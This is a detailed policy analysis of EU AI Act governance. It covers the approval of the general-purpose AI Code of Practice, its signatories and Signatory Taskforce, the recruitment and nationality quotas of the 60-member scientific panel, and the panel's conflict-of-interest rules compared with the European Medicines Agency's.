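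Critics could have argued that the Code failed the coverage test. Top-tier providers must assess systemic risks, so a code that leaves one out arguably doesn't cover that duty. Eight of the Act's negotiators had made much the same objection to the third draft in March 2025.

### The opinions of 1 August 2025

The Commission compared the Code's twelve commitments with the articles they were meant to implement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), an entry in a database that tracks digital regulation, the Commission matched the documentation form to the Act's list of required documents, and the rules on serious incidents and cybersecurity to the corresponding parts of Article 55. It concluded that the Code met the requirements of Article 56 and helped to apply the Act properly. The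 entry mentions no conditions, but notes that the Commission reserved the right to monitor, evaluate and possibly adapt the Code later.

The Board assessed the Code separately and reached the same conclusion. Both bodies had a strong practical reason to approve it. Providers' duties began to apply the next day, harmonised standards did not exist, and the Commission would have needed months to write its own common rules. Rejecting the Code would have left companies with only the broad wording of the Act.

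The AI Office was already acting as if approval was likely. On 17 July, it published the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which promised signatories "streamlined compliance", and it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. Companies therefore had to commit before they knew whether the Code would be approved. This carried less risk because Commission officials had commented on the drafts and the chairs had presented them to national representatives. The Commission and the member states had probably done most of their assessment before the text was final.

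On 9 July 2026, the Commission and the Board also found the code on labelling AI-generated content adequate. They have not yet rejected a code.

### What governments thought

Individual governments' views are hard to trace. The European Commission lists Board meetings on 30 June and 24 October 2025 and none in between, so members presumably agreed on their assessment in writing or on a call. The minutes of earlier meetings don't help much either. In March 2025, members agreed that the minutes would record a representative's position only on request, so a government could voice doubts about the Code without leaving a public record.

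According to the minutes of that March meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), members "welcomed the progress and recent changes" in the third draft, which had made it optional to assess discrimination. The day after the meeting, the eight negotiators sent their letter of protest. Several Board members complained about procedure, asking the Commission to consult member states more and to allow more time. The Office promised them a 3 April briefing on the draft.

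The wording of the minutes calls for some caution because the AI Office serves as the Board's secretariat. "Welcomed" could mean anything from enthusiasm to polite silence. Still, if several governments had thought the draft broke the Act, the minutes would probably include some sign of it, since they record the governments' complaints about deadlines.

The European Parliament had no part in the assessment. The secretariats of its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties had asked to observe the Board's meetings, but in March the Board decided only to analyse the request further. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's working group on the Act, called on every provider to sign the Code in full and urged the Commission and the member states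 to resist attempts to dilute it. Benifei had criticised the text himself, so he presumably preferred a weak code with many signatories to a failed one.

Chatham House points out that a 2024 report to the EU by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, named the AI Act as one of the "onerous" barriers to innovation. This gave governments a political justification for slowing the rules down if they wanted to. The Commission refused the two-year pause that European chief executives requested in July 2025. A year later, national governments had a formal say on delay as co-legislators on the Omnibus. Delay was the main subject of those negotiations, and the governments and the Parliament postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which the Code implements, though some governments may have wanted more delay.

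### What the experts could still do

Article 56 gave the drafters no role in assessing the Code. They could not vote on the assessment or withdraw their text, and they had no right to be heard if the Commission later interpreted a commitment in a way they had not intended. Like other academics, they could only explain their views in public.

The article had no procedure for editing a finished code, so the Commission and the Board could only accept the text or find it inadequate. With the duties about to start, this probably gave the chairs some leverage in the last weeks, although officials could press for changes until the day of publication.

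The Commission also took over the job of interpreting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report that its digital department published on 28 October 2026, is devoted to a single commitment. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. A signatory must assign four roles:

- risk oversight
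- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance

It must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

The report interprets the Code much as a court interprets legislation. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each rule, then turns the result into a checklist for companies. It does not list asking the drafters what they meant among its methods. That is normal for a law, whose drafters have usually moved on, but the Code's 13 drafters are identifiable and finished it only 15 months earlier. No law professor led the groups that wrote the safety chapter, which may be one reason it needed a legal interpretation so soon.

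The report's recommendations aren't binding, but a company's compliance team would be unwise to ignore a checklist published by the department that supervises the company.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Besides the large American providers and Mistral AI, they include smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, and business software companies such as IBM and ServiceNow. Many of them have no model in the top tier, so they have little to do under the safety chapter for now.

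The reported number of signatories has varied. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 in February 2026. The gap may exist because the Commission names only companies that agree to publication, because signatories can withdraw at any time, or because the counting methods differed.

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe. Google's Kent Walker also warned that the Code could slow down European AI, but Google signed. Two companies with similar complaints made opposite choices, which suggests that Meta's refusal had as much to do with strategy as with the text. Chatham House thinks many companies signed to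 avoid the legal and reputational risk of staying out.

Other large developers are missing from the list, including Apple, which was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are available in Europe.

xAI's choice is the most curious. The Safety and Security chapter, the only one it signed, is by far the longest and has ten of the Code's twelve commitments. The two chapters it turned down are less work, but they oblige a company to reveal more about what it trained on and to respect opt-outs, so xAI may have seen more commercial risk in them.

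The consequences of each choice are set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

| | Provider that signs | Provider that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the Code | Uses other adequate means, reports them to the AI Office and explains why they are enough |
| What the Office concentrates on | Whether the company keeps its commitments | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
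| Requests for information and access to models | Fewer, if the promise of less administrative burden holds | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Changing its mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefits for the others, so xAI is in the right-hand column for transparency and copyright.

The Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the Code submit a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in the Code. The Code is voluntary, so Meta did not have to accept the experts' text, but the AI Office can still use it as the benchmark for Meta's safety work.

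Signing the Code has real benefits, but they are easy to exaggerate. UGGC Avocats told clients that signing should bring a "presumption of compliance", while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warned that signing was not conclusive evidence of compliance. Crowell & Moring was right, because the Act gives that presumption to companies that follow a harmonised standard, not to those that follow a code. The AI Office did say that, at the start, it would regard signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out their commitments, for instance to improve their cybersecurity, and would not necessarily treat them as having broken those commitments.

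The promise of lighter treatment could first be tested on 24 August 2026, when the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these "simple" requests were less simple than their name suggested.

### The Signatory Taskforce

In February 2026, six months before enforcement began, the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Office chairs the taskforce, and its members are signatories. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories joined. A document called the Vademecum sets out the taskforce's rules of procedure and lists its members. Third parties can contribute. The taskforce must meet at least once a year but has met more often, holding its fourth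 meeting on 17 July 2026.

That meeting shows why the group matters to people outside it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which can allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. If every company used such a clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The Office told members that they should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The definition of "exceptional" matters a great deal, and the companies in the meeting had an interest in using the exception.

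The Office also went through Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter and told signatories to publish information on their crawlers and on how they respect opt-outs. This addressed rightsholders' main complaint, that they could not see what companies were doing, but they depended on the Office to raise it for them.

While the experts were drafting the Code, the chairs had to weigh what companies told them in the workshops against what everyone else told them through the Plenary. No one in the Taskforce has that job. Its rules let outsiders contribute, but that gives them less influence than a seat would, as civil society groups learned during the drafting. The Advisory Forum, the Act's stakeholder body, has no role in the Taskforce. It held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

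There is a reasonable case for keeping the Taskforce small. It can't change the text, and engineers may be more candid about what they find difficult if their critics are not listening. The AI Office, a public authority, chairs it and represents the public interest. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to investigate members and seek fines, but it also needs the signatories to stay, and they can leave at any time. It would help if the Office published detailed minutes and invited, for example, a rightsholders' group when the agenda includes copyright. Neither step would require a change in the law.

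### Who would rewrite the Code?

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate". In its FAQ, the Commission promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Commission can also start enforcing the duties for older models that summer, which is about the earliest that harmonised standards could arrive. The reviewers may have to decide whether to update the Code or prepare to replace it.

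The Commission described the procedure for updating the Code only in outline. The Office may propose a "streamlined process", and it will share any changes with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign the new version. The Commission doesn't mention independent chairs or a Plenary, and Article 56 doesn't require either. The labelling code suggests that the Commission still likes outside experts to draft new texts, but it could well handle smaller updates with the companies alone.

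Signatories would have considerable bargaining power in a revision of the Code, since each could decline to sign a stricter version. The Office can avoid this by issuing guidance on what the existing commitments mean, which needs no signatures. Guidance is quicker, but it gives the public even less say than the drafting did. If the Office chose a full revision, the Commission would judge it under the amended Article 56, with the member states as advisers.

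## How was the scientific panel recruited, and who sits on it?

The Commission chose the panel's 60 members from hundreds of applicants, under rules that national governments helped shape. Those rules reserve four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA) and give each EEA country a seat if it has a qualified applicant. The panel announced on 1 June 2026 met both targets. The rules are based on nationality rather than place of work, and at least six of the members who fill the European quota work in Britain or the United States.

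### How governments obtained their quotas

The AI Act called for fair representation of countries and genders on the panel and required the Commission to set out the details in an implementing act. A committee of national representatives must give its opinion before the Commission can adopt such an act, so governments had a chance to bargain. They already knew about the panel, which came up on 10 September 2024 at the AI Board's first official meeting after the Act entered into force, according to MLex's *EU's AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel*.

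Member states used their position to press for national quotas, according to Kai Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner had urged the AI Office in 2024 to recruit experts from abroad to lead the Code's working groups. He dislikes the quotas and cites no documents, so his account needs some caution, but it fits the procedure. The official reason, in the preamble to the regulation, is that the panel should be diverse and represent countries fairly, and both explanations could be true.

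The European Commission adopted the regulation on 7 March 2025, with these rules on who could sit on the panel:

- The panel can have no more than 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board.
- Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at least one member and no more than three.
- Nationals of those 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.
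- When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one whose gender is underrepresented.

The Commission can waive the minimum of one member per country if nobody from a country applied and met the criteria, or if giving that country a seat would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The maximum of three is firmer, because the preamble repeats that it applies "in any event". Countries outside the EEA have no individual limits and share the remaining seats.

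### What applicants had to show

The call for applications ran for 90 days, from 16 June to 14 September 2025, more than three times as long as the AI Office gave people who wanted to chair the Code's working groups. The European Commission asked for a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and for "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. Applicants also had to be independent of AI providers and show expertise in at least one of eight areas. They sent a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests, and the Commission would reject anyone who did not complete the declaration.

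The eight areas are mostly technical but leave some room for other disciplines. The first, on evaluating models, includes fundamental-rights assessments and economic analysis. The area on misuse lists discrimination among the systemic risks that members might work on, but the Code that the Commission published in the same summer as it was recruiting does not include discrimination among its four named risks. None of the areas mentions copyright.

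Applicants could add a statement from a public authority in an EEA country confirming their scientific expertise. The statement was optional, and governments had no right to nominate anyone, but it gave ministries a quiet way to support a candidate. Zenner warned the Commission not to "blindly trust" member states' recommendations.

These rules were clearer than those for choosing the chairs in 2024. Applicants to the panel could read in advance that geography and gender would count, whereas the AI Office mentioned them in 2024 only after it had chosen the chairs. But the Commission again gave no weights to its criteria, so applicants could not tell how much a strong publication record would count compared with, say, practical experience of testing models.

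Everyone who met the criteria but did not get a seat went on a reserve list, valid for the panel's two-year term. If a member leaves, the Commission can appoint a replacement from the list, aiming to keep the balance of expertise, countries and genders. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the members' names, CVs and declarations, but not the reserve list, so outsiders can't compare the members with the people on the list.

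### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The nationality quotas limited the Commission's choice of experts for the 60-member panel. One seat for each of the 30 EEA countries would fill half of it. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, had to be EEA nationals, so another 18 seats had to go to them, and none of those could go to a country that already had three. The other 12 seats were open to people of any nationality.

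The European Commission lists one country for each member. By that list, the panel has 49 EEA nationals, one more than the minimum, from 29 countries.

| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
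| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| Outside the EEA | Canada, United Kingdom, United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

Liechtenstein has only about 40,000 inhabitants, so the likeliest reason for its absence is that nobody qualified applied.

Under the regulation, only nationals of EU countries and of European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries in the EEA count toward the 80% quota. Switzerland is in EFTA but not the EEA, so Vincent Lenders, the Swiss member, is one of the 11 who don't count. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the press release that opened the call, described the quota as covering all EU and EFTA nationals, and Zenner also counted the Swiss. The Commission would have met the quota either way.

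Going by first names, roughly 25 of the 60 members are women, a slightly higher share than among the Code's 13 drafters.

### The argument over quotas

Zenner argued against national quotas in October 2025, while the Commission was still choosing panel members. He said that the field of advanced AI is young and that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus might not each have someone fully prepared for the job. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for gaps in expertise instead of giving every country a seat. He would have preferred to drop the quotas and look for leading researchers who deeply understand general-purpose models, including people who test them from outside the big companies.

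Zenner blamed the "mixed" results of earlier EU expert groups on the choice of AI generalists, who knew the public sector well but were far from the technology. He also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who could do the detailed work. He gave the Code as an example, crediting its adoption largely to the vice-chairs and the hours they put in.

The best argument for quotas also comes from the Code. In 2024, without quotas, the AI Office picked 13 drafters, none of them from the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004. Two years later, those countries have 18 of the panel's 60 seats. They very likely had suitable experts in 2024 too. The larger number of seats explains some of the difference, but the quotas also made the Commission look in places it had neglected.

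Choosing experts from many countries may also have practical benefits. The regulation lets market surveillance authorities in every member state ask the panel for help, partly to strengthen national capacity. Authorities may find it easier to approach an expert who speaks their language, and governments may accept the panel's advice more readily if they don't see it as the work of a few rich countries.

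The Commission did not follow Zenner's advice to use the exception, since it found an expert from every country except Liechtenstein. Whether this lowered the quality of the panel is hard to judge without the reserve list. The limit of three experts per country may have kept out more expertise than the minimum of one. Seven countries reached the limit, including Germany, France and Italy, so a fourth expert from any of them could not join, however qualified. Zenner's preferred exception would not have changed this, because it relaxes only the minimum.

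### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The Commission published a biography of each member but no figures for these groups. In its announcement of the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it describes the members as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact.

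At least 21 of the 60 members can be matched to an employer, using announcements by their institutions and, for those who drafted the Code, the posts they held in 2024. Eighteen work at universities, research institutes or both, and three at non-profits or think tanks. This sample probably makes the panel look more academic than it is, because universities are quick to announce such appointments.

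Sebastian Cygert, for example, works at both Gdańsk University of Technology and NASK, a Polish national research institute. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts him among its ten members on the panel, a sixth of the total.

The table compares the nationality of ten members with their workplaces.

| Member | Nationality | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Italy | University of Oxford |
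| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italy | University of Cambridge |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spain | University of Cambridge |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ireland | University of Cambridge |
| Haralambos Mouratidis | Greece | University of Essex |
| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuania | Center for AI Safety, United States |
| Veselka Boeva | Bulgaria | Blekinge Institute of Technology, Sweden |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egypt | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Germany, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
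| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukraine | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Germany, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
| Zhijing Jin | China | University of Toronto and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |

The first six count as Europeans under the regulation, although they work outside the EEA. For example, the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) describes the Greek member as director of the university's data science institute, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) describes one of the two Lithuanians as its research scientist. Boeva, whose appointment HINTS reports in *Researcher joins European Comission's AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), holds the Bulgarian seat and works at a Swedish university.

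Conversely, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced three new panel members, none of whom counts as European. If the four-fifths rule were based on workplace, the European total would lose six members and gain at most three, leaving it at 46, two below the minimum. A full count of employers could raise or lower that number, but the Commission clearly relied on Europeans working abroad to fill its quotas.

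This weakens some of the arguments on both sides. The Greek member works at an English university, so a Greek regulator who wants that member's help will have to look abroad, and the quotas do less for national capacity than they might appear to. They also probably reduce the panel's expertise less than Zenner feared, because the Commission could satisfy a government by choosing a national who had built a career at a leading centre abroad. Italy has the maximum of three members, but only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome lives and works in the country, according to Key4biz's *Nascono lo Scientific Panel e il Forum consultivo*. He told the Italian news site that the panel came from a strategic need to use Europe's scientific capacity.

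The regulation limits the number of members from one country but not from one employer. Three panel members work at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as many as come from Germany or from France. Two others, Charlotte Stix of Austria and Anna Katariina Wisakanto of Finland, used to belong to the centre. A panel that wants a range of views on systemic risk has some reason to consider where its members trained and worked as well as their nationality, although the centre's specialisation makes it an obvious place to recruit and the two former members are free to disagree with their former colleagues.

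### The Code's drafters on the panel

Four of the Code's 13 drafters are on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. The first three worked on the Safety and Security chapter. The Medical University of Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's scientific panel* (2026) calls the panel the Act's "central technical advisory body".

Castets-Renard co-wrote the copyright chapter. None of the call's eight areas covers copyright, but her wider field, the law of AI, data and online platforms, would fit the parts of the call on fundamental rights and governance.

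The four drafters on the panel could help the AI Office decide whether a company's safety measures are good enough, because they know why the chairs chose a particular wording and which alternatives the chairs rejected. But they may be inclined to defend their own text. They have only four of the panel's 60 votes, so they can't carry a decision alone, and the regulation lets the Commission consider possible conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks.

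It is unclear why the panel has only four of them, because the Commission has not published the list of applicants. Some of the others may have taken jobs that made them ineligible, and some may not have wanted to continue after ten months of unpaid drafting.

### The chair and vice-chair

The panel nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends two of its members for these posts by simple majority, which takes 31 votes, and the Commission appoints them. Panel members' terms can be renewed repeatedly, but the chair and vice-chair can serve only one further term in those posts.

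*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls them chair and vice-chair in its account of the Advisory Forum's 16 November meeting, which they joined with Jean Carberry, chair of the AI Board. The Commission had evidently accepted the panel's choice by then.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Cambridge centre. Moës is an economist by training, according to SCAI's conference biography *Nicolas MOES* (2025). He runs The Future Society, the non-profit that criticised the final Code in 2025. The Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës* adds that he worked on the drafting of the AI Act and on building its enforcement mechanisms, and that he represented Belgium on the international and European committees for AI standards until 2024. The vice-chair therefore knows the law and its unfinished standards well. He also has a public record of wanting stricter rules, which companies are likely to remember.

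The chair's job matters mainly because the Commission must consult the chair when deciding which members will carry out a task, including the rapporteur who leads it. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair can also have the panel's secretariat organise one. Officials from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, staff the secretariat.

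### Why the appointment took so long

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026. In 2024 the AI Office took just over five weeks to choose the chairs. The announcement gave no reason for the longer wait.

Officials had to read hundreds of applications and check declarations that went back five years and covered applicants' close relatives. They then had to choose 60 people who together satisfied the quotas, covered eight fields and balanced the genders, so each choice affected the others. For example, if the best expert on measuring computing power had been a fourth Spaniard, the Commission would have had to drop one of the other three or find someone else for that field.

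The Commission announced the panel on the same day as the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to Key4biz. If officials wanted to present the two bodies together, the panel may have had to wait for the Forum. Staff were also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026, fewer than the panel.

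Finally, the Commission had no pressing deadline. Neither the regulation nor the call set a date for the appointments, and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, two months after it announced the panel.

The delay did less harm than its length suggests, because an alert in the spring of 2026 would have reached an AI Office that could ask a company questions but not compel it to answer. But providers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the panel could have spent those ten months helping the Office develop its methods for evaluating models.

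Progress remained slow after the panel's members were appointed. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, the first time its members met in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed.

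## Are the conflict-of-interest rules strict enough, and what do they cost in expertise?

Members of the scientific panel must disclose far more about their ties to AI companies than the public learned about the Code's chairs. But the Commission decides case by case which ties matter, and it sets no waiting period for people who have just left an AI company or want to join one after their term. Stricter rules would make the panel's work easier to defend in court. They would also exclude some of the few people who have tested the most capable models, because testers have usually needed a company's permission.

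### What the chairs disclosed

The AI Office required the chairs to be independent and asked applicants to declare their interests. In the third draft of the Code, Peukert, Castets-Renard and the other drafters wrote that the Office had chosen them for their independence, "including absence of financial interests".

The official biographies showed where a drafter worked, but not whether the drafter owned shares in a provider, had advised one or ran a company-funded laboratory. Peukert's diary filled part of this gap for the copyright chapter, but he kept it voluntarily. Otherwise, readers had to trust that the Office had checked the declarations properly.

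### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The formal complaint about conflicts of interest concerned the firms the Commission paid to support the drafting. Kroet reports that the contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, which is part of the Accenture group, and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the arrangement in late April 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not responded and that they would complain to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 4 June.

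The campaigners argued that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to bring the AI assistant Copilot to French companies, and in 2024 it won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. Accenture earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

The Commission's tender excluded bidders with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance", so a commercial interest was disqualifying only if it could harm the work. The campaigners read the condition more broadly, as ruling out any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. Wavestone could presumably sell Copilot under a strict Code or a lenient one, so its interest in the details was indirect. The consultants' task is a better reason for concern, because they reportedly summarised written comments for the chairs, and a summary can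 leave out an argument without the commenter finding out.

Precedents supported the campaigners. In the 2020 case they cited, the Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired BlackRock, a very large investor, for a study on banking regulation and sustainability. Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* reports that the Ombudsman also called for new guidelines on such contracts. A European Ombudsman (2023) case summary describes a dispute over a study of EU merger policy that the Commission had given to a consultancy specialising in competition law. The Commission ended the contract because people might perceive the result as biased, and the Ombudsman closed the case.

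There is no public sign that the complaint about the Code has been resolved. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries by Anjinho into AI and the EU administration, none of them about the consultancies. They concern the Commission's transparency when it develops AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code, for example on reporting energy consumption. The remedy from 2023 would have been available for only a few weeks in any case, because the Commission published the finished Code five weeks after the planned filing date.

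### What panel members must declare

Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the same article, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. The European Commission added the details in Articles 10 to 13 of its 2025 regulation:

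- Members serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their work.
- During their term they may not be employees of a provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".
- They must declare any interest that may compromise their independence or that others may reasonably see as doing so, and they must update the declaration whenever their circumstances change.
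- They must sign a commitment to act in the public interest and a declaration of confidentiality.
- The panel's secretariat must publish their names, CVs and declarations.

The AI Office or the Commission may dismiss a member who breaks these rules, but neither has to.

The European Commission attached the declaration form to its 2025 call for applicants. Members must list jobs, consultancy work, unpaid posts and legal work from the past five years for any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. They must also list decision-making roles, voting seats on scientific advisory bodies, research support and expert testimony from the same period. They must declare current investments, patents and other intellectual property, and anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

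Close family means a spouse or registered partner, children (including the partner's children) and parents. A member who lives with a provider's employee, but is neither married to them nor in a registered partnership with them, would have to use the final heading.

The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies in a single PDF. In its guidance, it promises to use technical measures to keep the declarations out of search results. This protects members' relatives, but a journalist who searches for a member's name may not find the declaration.

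This is still more than other expert bodies on AI offer. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the UN's 40-expert panel for issuing its first report without declarations of members' interests. The panel named its funders, but not how much each gave or on what conditions.

### Which contracts "could affect" independence?

The ban covers only contracts that could affect a member's independence, so other contracts are presumably allowed. The Commission set no financial limit and gave no examples of harmless contracts.

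The ban needs some exception, because anyone who subscribes to a chatbot has a contract with its provider, as does a researcher who accepts the terms for using a model through its API. The ban also covers providers of any AI system, a much larger group than the developers of general-purpose models. A university that released a model could be a provider, and its professors would then be employees of a provider. The qualification comes at the end of the sentence, so it may apply to employment as well as contracts, which would solve this problem.

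The Commission left the qualification out of its 2025 call. Applicants could not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one from the day they applied until the end of their term. A member dismissed over a trivial contract could probably rely on the regulation's milder wording, because the regulation is the binding text. But the call's wording may have discouraged people with a small consultancy job or a testing agreement from applying.

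A critic could also object that the Act requires independence from "any provider" and that the Commission cannot relax the Act by regulation. The Commission's best answer is that the qualification only explains what independence means.

The ban covers only employment and contracts. Members must disclose other ties, and the Commission then decides what to do about them.

Members must declare a current investment in a company if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes, but no rule requires them to sell it. A member with €9,000 of shares in each of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company would have €27,000 invested in providers and would not have to declare any of it under this rule. The threshold is more useful for former employees who kept shares in an AI company, since their holdings are often much larger.

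The regulation has no waiting period for people who leave a provider and apply to the panel, but they would have to declare the job. It also does not stop members from joining a provider the day after their term ends, although the duty of confidentiality would still limit what they could reveal.

A research grant that a provider pays to a member personally will usually involve a contract, so the ban may apply. If the provider funds the member's university instead, the university signs the contract and the ban does not apply. Members must still declare any support to "the research entity" they belong to, including non-monetary support, which would cover free computing time. The form does not define the entity, so a professor might have to report money given to any department of her university, or only money given to her own laboratory. Members must also declare grants from foundations, including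 foundations linked to effective altruism, but the ban does not cover these grants because foundations are not providers.

The most serious gap in the rules concerns members whose employers test models for the companies that develop them. Such a member has no contract with the provider, but their salary may depend on their employer's contract, which would give them a reason to avoid offending the provider. The form requires the employer's name, the dates and a description of the work, but not a list of the employer's clients. Free access to a model might count as research support, but a paid testing contract probably does not, so it may appear only if the member mentions it under the final heading.

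### What happens to a declared interest?

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission staff review the declaration, and the AI Office can compare it with public information such as the applicant's publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member might have to stay out of certain meetings, take no part in drafting an opinion, or abstain from a discussion or vote.

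If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must also check whether this affects the member's other panel work and, if necessary, give that work to someone else.

These case-by-case decisions suit a small field in which many good candidates have some tie to declare. But outsiders can't see them, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the restrictions it imposes. A declaration might show that a member advised a provider in 2023 but not whether the member must stay out of decisions about that provider. Publishing the restrictions would not reduce the panel's expertise.

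The rules are also almost entirely about ties to companies. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, a panel member, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in summer 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The two roles may fit together well, since both involve giving the Office scientific advice. But the panel is also supposed to warn the Office about risks it may have missed, and members may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission could address the possible conflict by stating which panel business, if any, he stays out of.

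### The medicines agency's rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has faced the same problem with experts who work closely with drug companies. Uuk (2026) describes its rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. This waiting period also covers consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment, so a lecture organised by a company or a seat on a company's advisory board can count.

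| | Chairs of the Code | Scientific panel | EMA experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ties | No financial or other interest that could affect impartiality | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence | Restrictions on ties to the industry |
| Past ties | Declared if connected with the Code | Declared for five years; no waiting period | Waiting period of three years for employment |
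| Advice without a contract | No specific rule | Declared | Can count towards the waiting period |
| Family | No specific rule | Interests of spouse, children and parents declared | Current interests of close family covered |
| What the public sees | Short biographies | CVs and declarations | Declarations |
| Removal | No procedure in the call | Dismissal possible | Removal from the register of experts possible |

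The panel's disclosure rules go back five years, as do those of the European Food Safety Authority, according to Uuk. The main difference from the EMA's rules is that they set fixed consequences for a recent job in the industry, while the panel's rules leave the consequences to the Commission.

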